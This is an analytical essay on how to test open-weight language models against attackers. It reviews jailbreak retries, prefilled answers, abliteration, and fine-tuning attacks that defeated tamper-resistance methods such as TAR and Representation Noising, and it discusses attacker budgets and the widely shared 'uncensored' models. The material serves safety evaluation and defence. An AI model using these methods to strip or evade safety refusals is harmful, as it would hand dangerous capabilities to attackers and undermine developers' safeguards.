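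In hacking, tools matter even more, because the attacker wants the model to act. In a joint assessment of the earlier Kimi K3, published by NIST (the US standards agency that houses CAISI), UK and US testers put the model in a simulated company network where a complete attack took 32 steps. The model reached step 17 on average. According to the trade publication TechInformed, this was easier than a real attack because the testers gave the model initial access to the network, built in a route to the goal, included no defenders and did not penalise commands that would have set off alerts. A question-and-answer test could not have produced this result, which applies to an attacker who has tools and is already inside an undefended network.

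### A hundred attempts

Suppose an attack succeeds on 2% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The attacker's chance of at least one success passes 50% at the 35th attempt. A company hosting the model might notice 34 refused requests about nerve agents and close the account, but no one monitors requests that attackers run on their own machines.

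The 87% figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent, and it could be too high or too low if they aren't. If the software always picks the most probable token, the model will give essentially the same answer every time, so 100 attempts are hardly more likely to succeed than one. An inference-control attacker can avoid this by making the sampling more random.

A more common problem is that the 2% is an average over different requests. If two requests in every 100 always succeed and the other 98 never do, an attacker who tries each request 100 times still succeeds on only 2% of them. If half the requests succeed 4% of the time and the other half never do, the attacker succeeds on about 49%. Any such variation between requests lowers the result below 87%.

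Attackers who read each refusal and reword their next request can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Their chance of success rises as they learn, so their success rate over the first few attempts understates what they will eventually achieve.

The same uncertainty applies to K3.1 Pro's 0.3%. If every direct request had a 0.3% chance of being answered on each attempt, 1,000 attempts would get an answer to about 95% of them. If a handful of requests accounted for all the compliance, the extra attempts would gain almost nothing. A tester can find out by repeating every request many times and reporting the results for each one. The prefill study did this for 50 models using 115 plain queries. Some models answered most of the harmful requests at least once without any trick, while others kept refusing most of them.

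Retries help most when the attacker can recognise a success. A hacker can run each exploit and keep the one that works, but a novice with 100 different laboratory protocols has no safe way to tell which is correct. Counting a model as successful if any of 100 attempts succeeds is therefore fair for exploits but overstates the risk for protocols. Averages in hacking tests can also understate what an attacker with several tries could achieve. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, about half the attack, but TechInformed reports that it completed the whole attack in at least one attempt.

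### What a test report has to record

A result for either class is hard to interpret unless the testers state:

- which parts of the text the attacker could write, including the system prompt and the start of the answer;
- how many attempts the attacker had at each task, and whether one success was enough;
- the sampling settings, the longest answer allowed and any rounding of the weights;
- every tool, including any documents supplied and whether the model could reach the internet;
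- the scaffold, and how many steps or how much text it allowed per attempt;
- the attacker's time, with the time spent finding the attack kept separate from the time spent on each task.

Sampling settings are easy to overlook because most testers keep the developer's defaults. The prefill study used the defaults for most models and limited answers to harmful requests to 4,096 tokens. Defaults make models easier to compare, but attackers can change them, and a model that refuses at the default settings may comply at others. The length limit can also distort results, because a model that reasons at length could reach the limit before it gets to the harmful part of its answer, and a judge would then record a safe response.

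An evaluation should record two times for a reusable attack, the time to develop it and the time to use it again. The supplied opening for DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 150 minutes to develop, but using it again takes seconds. FAR.AI now ranks models by the cost of finding such an attack. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the amount an attacker would have to spend on a reliable jailbreak varies more than a hundredfold across four leading hosted models. For two of them, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many requests, below an estimated $14,000. This cost is more informative than a refusal rate, but it applies to attacks on a hosted model. If a company published the same weights, attackers would no longer have to get past its filters and account checks, so evaluators would have to measure the cost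 again.

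## Attackers who change the weights

Prompting and inference-control attackers have to work with the model as its developer published it. Someone who has downloaded the weights can also change them, either by training the model further or by editing the numbers directly. Researchers have spent several years building safeguards meant to survive such changes. Most of these safeguards withstood the attacks their inventors tried but later failed against attacks by other people, some of which took less effort.

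### Ways to change a model

Attackers who fine-tune a model continue its training. In supervised fine-tuning, they supply text for the model to imitate, usually requests paired with the answers they want. In reinforcement learning, they supply tasks and a way to score attempts. The model tries each task many times, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Reinforcement learning suits an attacker who can recognise a good answer but has no examples to copy, as in hacking, where a program can check whether an exploit works. OpenAI used reinforcement learning when testing gpt-oss, but most tests of tamper resistance use only supervised fine-tuning.

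Both kinds of training can adjust every weight or only a small adapter. Training an adapter takes much less memory, and it can also defeat some safeguards that withstand full training.

Weight-editing attackers change a model's weights without training it. Their best-known method is abliteration. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on one pattern of internal activity, and abliteration alters the weights to suppress that pattern. It takes a few hundred example prompts.

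Researchers have tested four other operations much less:

- Pruning deletes weights, usually to make a model smaller.
- Quantization stores each weight less precisely, usually to save memory.
- Merging combines the weights of several models, for instance by averaging them.
- Distillation trains a second model to imitate the first one's outputs.

People make all of these changes for ordinary reasons, and each can weaken a model's safeguards. In a March 2026 survey, Casper and colleagues noted that nobody had yet studied these changes as deliberate attacks on models trained to resist tampering. In November, Tse and colleagues wrote that current safeguards typically fail across the whole range of possible changes. Developers can reasonably assume this, but most of the published evidence concerns fine-tuning.

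Distillation fits awkwardly into the release game's classes because it changes a second model instead of the released weights. The game can still cover distillation, since the attacker may hand over any working system, but the rules must specify whether the attacker may use a second model.

### Removing a refusal and adding a capability

A model may fail to help with a harmful task because it refuses or because it doesn't know how, and an attacker has to do very different things in each case.

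Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn from a large collection of text. Refusal training comes later and leaves that knowledge in place. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that hostile fine-tuning therefore often just removes the refusal, and the model then uses what it already knew.

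Removing a model's refusals takes little data. Hossain and colleagues did it to a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters using 64 harmful examples. O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens of text to try to teach hazardous biology to models that had never seen it, with limited success. Even if each of the 64 examples was 1,000 tokens long, the second attack used more than 4,000 times as much text. The models and the measures of success differ, so the ratio is only a rough guide.

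Refusals can also disappear by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on harmless data, as a company might do to adapt one to its business, made them more willing to answer harmful requests. An attacker with no harmful examples can take advantage of this. But harmless data should not give a model specialist knowledge it never had.

It is hard to tell from a model's wrong answers whether an unlearning method has removed the knowledge or only kept the model from showing it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest testing this by fine-tuning the model on data that contains nothing about the topic and checking whether the knowledge returns, which would mean the model still had it.

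### The first claims and their re-tests

In 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues published TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), one of the first safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with limited computing power, who might train for 500 steps. To apply TAR, the developer repeatedly simulates a short hostile fine-tuning run, measures how dangerous the attacked copy has become, and adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less.

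They tested TAR on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, using multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. Guessing scores 25%.

| Safeguard | Correct before attack | Correct after attack (average) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.5% | 70.5% |
| Best of the earlier methods after attack | 29.9% | 61.3% |
| TAR | 28.1% | 35.2% |

The improvement came with a drop in the model's score on general-knowledge questions outside biology, from 67.3% to 54.7%, a loss of nearly a fifth. In the release game, a developer with a 5% limit on lost usefulness could not have entered this model.

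The 35.2% is also an average over 26 attacks, whereas a real attacker needs only the best one. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledge that TAR's resistance varied when the attacker trained an adapter or used some learning rates outside the range simulated in TAR's training.

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and Representation Noising, a safeguard that Rosati, Wehner and colleagues had published the same year. They mainly used the kinds of fine-tuning that the developers had said their methods could withstand. TAR's developers claimed at the time that it resisted 5,000 steps of fine-tuning and 28 "adversaries", but in the biology tests, 20 of the 28 were the same attack on the same dataset with different settings.

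Repeating the attacks was enough to break both safeguards. Qi and colleagues ran three of the original attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random seed, which controls the randomness in training. The best run of each attack raised the model's score on the biology questions above 60%. The original paper had reported about 45% for one of these attacks and no success for the other two. The published tests of Representation Noising had used a fixed order of training examples. With the order shuffled, the worst of five runs produced a model about as harmful as the unprotected one at two of the three learning rates.

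They also investigated why TAR had seemed to work. The first few steps of hostile training greatly changed the weights, which probably broke the model before it could learn anything. When the training started more gently, the attack reliably recovered the knowledge. The safeguard had depended on the attacker's training run going wrong, a problem that people who train models deal with routinely.

Neither TAR nor Representation Noising passed the unlearning test. Training the TAR model on the biology text it was supposed to retain brought back most of the hazardous knowledge that the method should have removed. Training the model protected by Representation Noising on a hundred harmless questions and answers largely restored its harmful answers.

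An early version of TAR failed even when the attacker did no training. When Qi and colleagues put the biology questions into the model's usual chat format and read its full answers, which anyone with chat access could do, the model's score rose from chance to above 45%. A later version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

The TAR paper now claims resistance to hundreds of training steps, which fits the limit of several hundred that Casper and colleagues found in outside tests. They contrast that limit with inventors' reports of resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but part of the difference comes from counting examples instead of steps. Each step usually processes a batch of examples, so 10,000 examples at 32 per step is only about 310 steps. However, TAR's original claim was in steps, and the re-tests broke TAR with runs of 1,000 steps.

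Qi and colleagues recommend making claims the way manufacturers of safes do. A safe with a TL-15 rating can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers know which tools the rating covers and for how long, and they don't take it to mean the safe is impossible to open.

### Filtering the training data

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues instead kept hazardous material out of the training data. They compiled a list of terms from papers related to biological threats and flagged every training document that contained at least two of the terms. Their strictest version dropped all the flagged documents, about 8% of the pretraining collection. A milder version used a small classifier to review some of the flagged documents and keep the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

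O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them on papers related to biological threats for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. They reported that the filtered models resisted this attack better than models with the other safeguards they tested, by more than a factor of ten. The filtered models also passed the unlearning test, since training on ordinary encyclopedia text did not improve their answers about biological threats. The same training quickly defeated circuit breaking, the safeguard that scrambles a model's processing of a topic.

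The attack used ten thousand steps rather than several hundred, but it took only 17 hours on two graphics processors, which would cost about $100 if each rents for $3 an hour. The attack was also fairly narrow. O'Brien and colleagues ran it four times, twice on the full model and twice with adapters, using one learning rate. In Rosati and colleagues' terms for such guarantees, the result would be attack-relative.

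Rosati and colleagues' experiments on these models give a reason to be careful with step counts. They had made the filtered model learn faster by rescaling some of its weights without changing its answers. They also rescaled the unfiltered model to make it learn more slowly. This raised the median number of updates it needed to reach 60% on the training questions from 125 to 225, more than the 150 that the filtered model needed without rescaling. A developer could therefore make a model look tamper-resistant without removing anything from it, and an attacker could simply reverse the change. These runs lasted only 293 updates, so they do not show whether filtering's advantage would last over 10,000 updates.

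Filtering also seems to work better for some hazards than for others. Casper and colleagues conclude from the available studies that it works for whole fields of science, but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity or for some narrow scientific topics. OpenAI's attempt at filtering for gpt-oss was ineffective. Filtering may be especially difficult for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

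O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology to the training data, so that an attacker would get wrong answers. This did not clearly improve on filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better on multiple-choice tests.

### TamperBench

Researchers had tested their own safeguards with different attacks and measures, so the results weren't comparable. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to put models through the same tests. They tested 21 Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters, including five versions of one Llama model with added safeguards.

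They used nine attacks. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, to imitate a user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Six fine-tune it on harmful data, and one disturbs the model's internal activity while it runs. For each result, they ran 40 trials and chose the most harmful one that stayed within their 10% limit on losses in a general test.

An automated judge, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. These are the average scores for the six attacks that used harmful data:

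| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 0.82 |
| Fine-tuning an adapter | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | 0.79 |
| Fine-tuning in several languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a changed style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with a jailbreak, training the model to comply with a particular kind of prompt. The version with competing objectives did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, but its lead over plain fine-tuning is small, and an attacker could have used either. For every model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Disturbing internal activity had a comparatively mild effect on the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

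The added safeguards made little difference. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but the protected model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, versus 45% for the original. Part of that drop occurred because it didn't answer in the required format. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven safeguards, including TAR, to three models themselves, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful.

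One of their experiments shows how much a result depends on the attacker's budget. They weakened the adapter attack by limiting it to 64 steps and using only 2% harmful examples in the data. A safeguard called Booster, with its settings tuned against this weaker attack, cut a Qwen model's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, every version of Booster and TAR that they tried scored at least 0.82, so a developer who ran only the weak attack could have greatly overestimated Booster's protection.

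TamperBench provides better evidence about refusals than about dangerous capabilities. Hossain and colleagues did not test models with filtered training data, and StrongREJECT does not check whether instructions would work. *Fool's Gold* (2026), which proposes deceiving attackers as a defence, similarly criticises benchmarks of this kind for scoring whether safety survives tampering without checking that the extracted content is true.

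### Defences that fail without fine-tuning

Researchers designed most tamper-resistant safeguards on the assumption that the attacker would fine-tune the model. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues tested TAR and SEAM against two attacks that involve no training: abliteration and writing the start of the model's answer. SEAM is designed to make hostile fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities.

On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, abliteration raised the share of harmful answers from 2% to 73% with SEAM and from 5% to 26% with TAR. Supplying the start of the answer added only four percentage points in each case, but Kuo and colleagues used one generic opening and did not try to improve it.

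These figures somewhat overstate how well abliteration works. Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of the edit on each request and counted a success if any version worked. With a single version chosen in advance, the attack succeeded 58% of the time against SEAM but only 6% against TAR, barely more than with no attack. As with repeated prompts, the extra versions mainly help attackers who can recognise a good answer.

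Kuo and colleagues also built a safeguard of their own, ART, which rehearses abliteration in the way that TAR rehearses fine-tuning. A further experiment on the same model compared the two:

| Safeguard | Harmful answers after fine-tuning | Harmful answers after abliteration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.6% | 99% |
| TAR | 50.4% | 83% |
| ART | 76.8% | 65% |
| TAR and ART | 43% | 67% |

TAR helped more against fine-tuning, the attack it was built for. ART helped against abliteration and did nothing against fine-tuning. Abliteration succeeded against TAR 83% of the time here but 26% of the time in the first experiment, which used the same model and benchmark, so the figures depend on the set-up.

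If an evaluator set the release game's threshold at 70%, TAR would pass against the fine-tuning attack and fail against abliteration, and ART would do the opposite. The evaluator could not have predicted either result from the other. A 70% threshold is far too lenient for a real release, and at 40% every model in the table would fail both tests.

Cryptographers have proved many such separations. For example, Bellare and colleagues built schemes that met one definition of security and failed another. But for open-weight models, only the failures are certain, since a better fine-tuning attack might push TAR above 70% too.

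A good result against one class of attackers carries over only to attackers whose capabilities that class includes, not to everyone who uses simpler methods or less compute. Abliteration needs less compute than fine-tuning, but it is a different operation, so an attacker limited to fine-tuning cannot perform it. This explains these results, which look odd if one ranks attackers who fine-tune above those who use methods that need no training.

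An attacker can also get the effect of abliteration without changing the weight files, by suppressing the same internal pattern while the model runs. This is inference control, which the release game includes in its fine-tuning class. The evaluations of TAR and SEAM therefore did not cover the whole class, and calling their results "resistance to fine-tuning attackers" overstates them.

*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that fine-tuning tests are incomplete for open-weight models because users can manipulate prompts or internal activity at much lower cost. An evaluator with little money should probably start with these attacks. If one succeeds, anyone who can use the model can already bypass its safeguards, so there is less need to pay for a long training run.

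### Leaving out the obvious attack

A threat model can also exclude an attack by name. *Gradient Immunity* proposes adding a small component after a model's last layer. When someone fine-tunes the model on a harmful example, the component stops the training signal from reaching the earlier layers, so the model learns nothing from the example. A second component reverses the first one's effect on the output, so the model still answers questions as it did before.

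After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, an unprotected Llama model reportedly gave harmful answers to 74% of the requests in one benchmark. The protected model's rate stayed at 1% after the same attack.

An attacker's obvious response is to remove the component. The paper excludes this attack from consideration, along with bypassing, replacing or separately retraining the component, on the grounds that such attacks are "substantially more expensive than ordinary downstream fine-tuning". It assumes that the developer has protected the component, for example by encrypting it or fusing it with neighbouring parts of the model, so that an attacker would have to reconstruct or retrain part of the model to remove it. The attacker in the experiments, who has one graphics processor and about 100 harmful examples, might not be able to do that.

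This could be right for a component that is hard to separate, but the paper supports it only with a theoretical discussion and does not measure how much effort removal takes. Its experiments insert the component and the piece that reverses it as separate modules. Since the second cancels the first, deleting both would restore the original, unprotected model. If the published files kept the modules separate, removing them might take less effort than fine-tuning, when it was supposed to take more. The paper does state that it evaluates the blocking mechanism and does not present a finished product.

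The experiments give the defender a second advantage because, for two of the three datasets, the attacker trained on the same 100 examples the developer had used to build the component. The generalization condition in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* requires a defence to work on examples the defender has not used. *Gradient Immunity* acknowledges that harmful examples outside the component's coverage can gradually weaken the protection.

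Even if nobody could remove the component, it would not hinder attackers who leave the weights unchanged. It is designed to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour, so a jailbreak or a supplied opening should work as well as before.

An evaluator can safely exclude an attack that would work against any release, such as training a model from scratch. Removing the component, however, defeats this particular safeguard, so the evaluator should allow it and count the time and computing it takes against the attacker's budget. If a skilled engineer tried to remove the component and reported the hours and computing used, the developer could compare them with what fine-tuning requires.

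## The attacker's resources and the sharing of modified models

Two attackers with the same permissions can have very different chances of success. Suppose both may fine-tune a model, and a graphics processor rents for $3 an hour. The first attacker has $100, which pays for about 33 hours, roughly the computing that O'Brien and colleagues used to train a filtered model on biology papers. The second has $1 million and could repeat that run 10,000 times with different settings, or repeat it a few hundred times and spend the rest on people to write better training data. A safeguard that stops the first attacker may not stop the second, so an adversary class needs a budget as well as a list of permitted operations. Testers must also choose the budget's units.

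### Steps, tokens, computing, money and hours

Most research on tamper resistance measures attacks in training steps. Step counts are easy to reproduce, but a step may process eight examples or 800. Rosati and colleagues also changed the number of steps an attack needed just by rescaling a model's weights.

Counting tokens of training text avoids the problem of batch size. But training on the same text takes about ten times as much computing for a model with ten times as many weights, so using up a limit of 300 million tokens is much harder with a large model than with a small one. Tokens also differ in value. A million tokens of expert laboratory notes could teach a model more about a pathogen than a billion tokens of forum posts.

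Evaluators also limit how many tokens a model may write while it works on a task. Zhang cites research by the UK AI Security Institute in which models succeeded at more hacking tasks when they had larger token budgets, and infers that earlier evaluations with smaller budgets underestimated attackers. In April 2026, Moonshot charged $3 per million output tokens for its Kimi K2.5 model, so $1,000 bought about 333 million tokens. At that price, a tester who stops the model after a million tokens is simulating an attacker willing to spend only $3 on the task.

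Processor-hours allow a fairer comparison between models of different sizes, provided that testers count every run. An attacker starting from nothing would need all 40 trials that TamperBench ran to find each attack's most harmful settings, while one who copied those settings would need only one run. Processor-hours don't account for data and labour, which may cost more than computing when teaching a model something new.

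An evaluator can add up the prices of all the attacker's resources to get a single budget, but prices change. The weights stay public while computing gets cheaper, so $10,000 may buy a much stronger attack three years after release than on the day of release.

An attack's total cost can also differ from what a particular attacker has to pay. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, gives the example of an estimate that a way to break into the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. A state that already has a stock of such tools pays far less to use one again. A company with its own computing cluster and a working fine-tuning system can attack one more model for little more than the cost of electricity and a few days' work. Some resources are hard to buy at any price, such as the help of a virologist who knows what the work is for.

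Expert hours measure skill, which attackers often lack, but the hours an attack requires can fall sharply when someone releases a tool. The research behind abliteration has been public since 2024. According to the law firm Akerman, a tool called Heretic now automates the process, needs no specialist knowledge and runs in minutes on consumer hardware. An evaluator who budgeted 40 hours of an engineer's time for that attack in 2024 would now have to cut the figure to almost nothing. A short test may also understate what an attacker with more time could do because, as Zhang notes, participants may spend the first part getting used to the environment.

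Each unit leaves out something different, so testers should record all of them, along with the prices they used to convert hours and computing into money. Readers who think those prices are wrong can then recalculate the total.

### What twelve developers say about attackers

By April 21, 2026, twelve developers had published safety policies explaining how they would handle severe risks from their models. Zhang extracted from these policies every description of an attacker who might use a model for a cyberattack or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

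The most exact description of an attacker came from Magic, a company that builds coding models. Its policy describes a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, "spending 3 months and $1m in compute". Meta's policy refers to "a well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" without explaining how much money or skill that means. OpenAI's mentions "professional hackers". Zhang found no description of an attacker for either area in the policies of Cohere, NAVER or Nvidia.

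Even Magic's description would not be enough to set up a test, because it gives the attacker's education, time and computing budget but not whether the attacker may retrain the model or only use it. The policy of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, lists "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage", which is close to a list of permitted operations, but it sets no limit on money or time. A tester would need something like both descriptions together.

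Several of these companies also promise realistic tests. OpenAI, for example, wants its testers to approximate the high end of what attackers could get out of a model. Zhang objects that nobody can check whether a test is realistic without knowing which attacker it should resemble. One of Zhang's examples is whether to count an attack as successful if it works at least once in five attempts or at least once in 100. If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of working, the first rule gives a success rate of about 10% and the second about 87%. Which rule is realistic depends on how long the attacker can keep trying.

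Most of the developers in the survey keep their best models on their own servers. Zhang found that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had largely not published descriptions of attackers, although they are the ones who cannot correct a mistake after release. Z.ai has since helped write a framework that describes four types of user, but the framework gives no figures for their budgets.

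### Six attributes and one attacker

Zhang's remedy is a form with six entries, each with four or five tiers. A complete profile picks one tier, or a range of tiers, for each entry. The last column below shows the form filled in for one of Zhang's examples, a radicalised person with graduate training in microbiology who works alone and has access to a shared university laboratory.

| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest | Graduate researcher |
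|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Prompts a model through existing interfaces; runs their own copy; builds tools and workflows around it; changes the weights; advances the field | 2 |
| Prior domain knowledge | None; knows the concepts; can plan an approach; can carry it out and fix problems; complete mastery | 3 |
| Organisational capacity | One to four people doing everything; a group with an informal leader; a group with fixed roles; a central command; a lasting institution | 1 |
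| Operational infrastructure | Public resources; restricted resources that someone else controls; purpose-built resources of their own; large-scale facilities | 2 |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more | 1 |
| Time horizon | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer | 4 |

A test for this attacker should differ from a test for a novice. The researcher already understands microbiology, so Zhang suggests measuring whether the model helps expert participants with planning and logistics, instead of quizzing it on facts. Testers could also give the model the steps that the researcher would already know, so that it doesn't fail on something the researcher wouldn't need help with.

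Some evidence supports the financial tiers. Zhang drew on a study of 40 terrorist plots in Western Europe, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 prices. The attacks of September 11, 2001 cost about $900,000, which puts them in the third tier. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its sarin programme, which puts it in the fifth. Zhang acknowledges that there is little evidence for the most expensive operations, because they are rare and their finances are hard to reconstruct.

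Real people can be hard to sort into the table's tiers. Zhang describes the researcher as having little experience with AI beyond basic consumer products, but puts them in the second tier for technical sophistication, whose members run their own models. An evaluator would test a prompting attacker if they followed the description, but an inference-control attacker if they followed the tier. A good tool can also let people carry out attacks above their tier. Zhang puts abliteration in the fourth tier, for experts, but people with no specialist knowledge can do it with Heretic.

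The form allows 12,500 different profiles, and many of them cannot be ranked against each other by strength. Zhang's second example is a criminal group of five with more money, people and technical skill than the researcher, and better equipment, but less knowledge of its field and only a week to act. A good test result against either one would not cover the other. A result carries over only to attackers who are no stronger on any of the six attributes and who have the same goal and permissions. The form describes one attacker precisely, but developers need to choose a few profiles that together cover the attackers they worry about.

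### One ladder of attackers

RAND took the opposite approach and put all attackers on a single scale. Its five "operational capacity" levels describe people who might steal a model's weights from a company:

1. amateurs;
2. professionals who take opportunities as they arise;
3. crime syndicates and insiders;
4. routine operations by leading state-level hacking organisations;
5. the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

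These labels have more specific definitions. The second level, for example, describes one person who is competent in information security and has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. The fifth describes about 1,000 leading specialists working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

Each level includes the abilities of the levels below it. A system that withstands a third-level attacker should therefore also withstand the first two, which makes results much easier to use than with Zhang's 12,500 profiles. RAND has since reused the levels in a report on protecting the technical know-how behind AI. The scale's drawback is that money, skill, staff and equipment all rise together. RAND admits that the scale simplifies, and it fits some attackers badly. A microbiologist with a university laboratory and no hacking skills would sit near the bottom of a scale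 designed for computer break-ins, but could be more dangerous with a biology model than a crime syndicate.

The levels are of limited use for open-weight models, since nobody needs to steal weights that are free to download, but model evaluators could borrow RAND's approach. RAND listed 38 methods of attack and consulted experts on how feasible each was for attackers at each level, on a scale from 1 to 5. It judged eight likely to be infeasible at the first three levels but feasible at the fourth or fifth. A similar table for open-weight models would list prefilled answers, abliteration, adapters, full fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and give the weakest kind of attacker who could realistically carry out each. Testers could then see which attacks they must try before claiming that a model resists attackers at a given level.

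### Scoring the attack

Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying the security of products such as smartcards, infers how capable an attacker must be from what the attack requires. Under the method in Common Criteria (2022), testers who find a way to break a product rate the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, opportunity to access it, and equipment that the attack requires. The total determines the "attack potential" someone would need, on a scale of Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, and High. FMV, which certifies products in Sweden, lists a fifth category, Beyond High.

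GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, summarises the points for each factor. Time ranges from 1 point for less than a week to 19 for more than six months. Expertise ranges from 0 for a layperson to 8 for several experts. Knowledge ranges from 0 for public information to 11 for critical secrets. Opportunity ranges from 0 for unlimited access to 10 for difficult access. Ordinary equipment scores 0.

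Common Criteria was not written for language models, but an evaluator could use it to rate the removal of refusals with Heretic from a model small enough for a home computer:

| Factor | What the attack requires | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes | 1 |
| Expertise | None | 0 |
| Knowledge | Public | 0 |
| Opportunity | Unlimited, on the attacker's own machine | 0 |
| Equipment | Consumer hardware | 0 |
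| Total | | 1 |

This rating is near the minimum, so the attack falls in the Basic category. An attack that took several experts more than six months would score 27 before any points for special equipment.

Publishing a model's weights removes much of what would normally make an attack difficult. The knowledge and opportunity factors can together add as many as 21 points for a product that its maker keeps secret and hard to reach. For an open-weight model, opportunity always scores 0, and knowledge does too unless the safeguard depends on something the developer did not publish, such as its training data. The other factors are time, expertise and equipment, and a good public tool reduces all three. Common Criteria warns that attack tools on the internet can substantially increase an attacker's capabilities.

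The standard also has a clear rule for passing and failing. If a developer claims resistance to Basic attackers, any attack within those attackers' reach is a failure. Testers must also report any attacks they find that need a stronger attacker, as "residual vulnerabilities", but these do not cause failure. Model evaluators should adopt the same rule. A report could then state both that a safeguard withstood everything a layperson could do in a week and that an expert removed it in a month, whereas many current reports would give only the first result.

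Adding up the points is the weakest part of the method. An attack that takes a layperson more than six months scores 19, while one that takes several experts less than a week scores 9. A terrorist group with plenty of patient amateurs but no experts might manage only the first. The total doesn't show which resource the attacker would run out of first, so evaluators should publish the separate scores as well.

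Smartcard testers distinguish between the effort of finding an attack and the effort of repeating it, for instance after someone has published a script online. This distinction also matters for shared models. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020), testers score the two efforts separately and add the scores. In GlobalPlatform's summary, an attack that takes more than four months to find and less than a day to repeat scores 6 points for finding it and 3 for repeating it.

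Adding the two scores makes sense for the first attacker, who has to do both, but it overstates what later attackers need. Even the separate score for repeating an attack can be too high for an open-weight model. A smartcard thief with a script must still attack each new card, while someone who wants an open-weight model without refusals can download a copy that another person has already modified instead of repeating the attack.

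### When one attacker does the work for everyone

This causes trouble for any class that an evaluator defines by resources. Suppose tests show that a model withstands everyone with less than $10,000. If one person with $50,000 breaks the safeguard and publishes the result, people with no money or skill can have it the same day. What an attacker can do is therefore the greater of two things:

attacker's reach = max(best system they can build, best shared system they can run)

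A developer who tests only what weak attackers can build overlooks the modified models those attackers can get from others. A claim that a model resists weak attackers stops being true once a stronger attacker shares a modified version with them.

Sharing also weakens claims that allow for a small chance of failure. In the release game, a model can count as resistant if each attacker has at most a 5% chance of winning. If 50 attackers each have a 5% chance and try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and one success is enough if that attacker publishes the modified model. The attempts may not be independent, since people copy each other's methods, but one attacker's chance of success is still a poor guide to the chance that someone in a community succeeds. RAND similarly warns that its feasibility scores describe one operation, not the combined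 chance of many.

People share modified models in large numbers. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored" in July, and that many remained in November. The public radio station WYSU (2026) reports over 6,000 abliterated models alone in May, up from about 600 in 2024. Such counts depend on which labels the researcher includes. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) drew on 8,608 repositories of modified models. It tested 20 such models and found that they complied with unsafe requests much more often than unmodified models, which complied 19.2% of the time on average.

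The number of files doesn't measure how many people use them or for what, and many of the files may be variants of the same few models. Heretic's developer told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals only turns a model into "an answering machine", and security researchers have good reasons to want one. But an attacker needs only one good model, so which models are on the list matters more than the number of files.

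The list includes some of the most capable open-weight models. Stokel-Walker found modified versions of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, including one of GLM-5.3 that, according to its uploader, refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, the original GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In early October, Hugging Face took down one modified version that its creator had advertised for offensive hacking, but left others online. Hugging Face's rules forbid models designed for unauthorised access, and a model without refusals is not necessarily designed for that.

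### Are the largest models too expensive to misuse?

Tse and colleagues accept that a single modification can put an unsafe model in the hands of many users, but point out that running and fine-tuning the largest models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They conclude that most of the risk from modifying frontier models comes from well-resourced attackers.

Few lone attackers could afford to own the hardware that Kimi K3.1 Pro needs. Its weights alone take up about 1.5 terabytes of memory, even at four bits each. Holding them would require at least 19 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which would cost about $760,000 at Zhang's price of roughly $40,000 per processor.

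Renting 19 processors at $3 an hour each costs $57 an hour, or about $1,400 for a full day. In Zhang's terms, renting moves the attacker from the third financial tier to the bottom of the second. The attacker would still need to know how to set up a model across many processors, and Tse and colleagues are right that this takes expertise.

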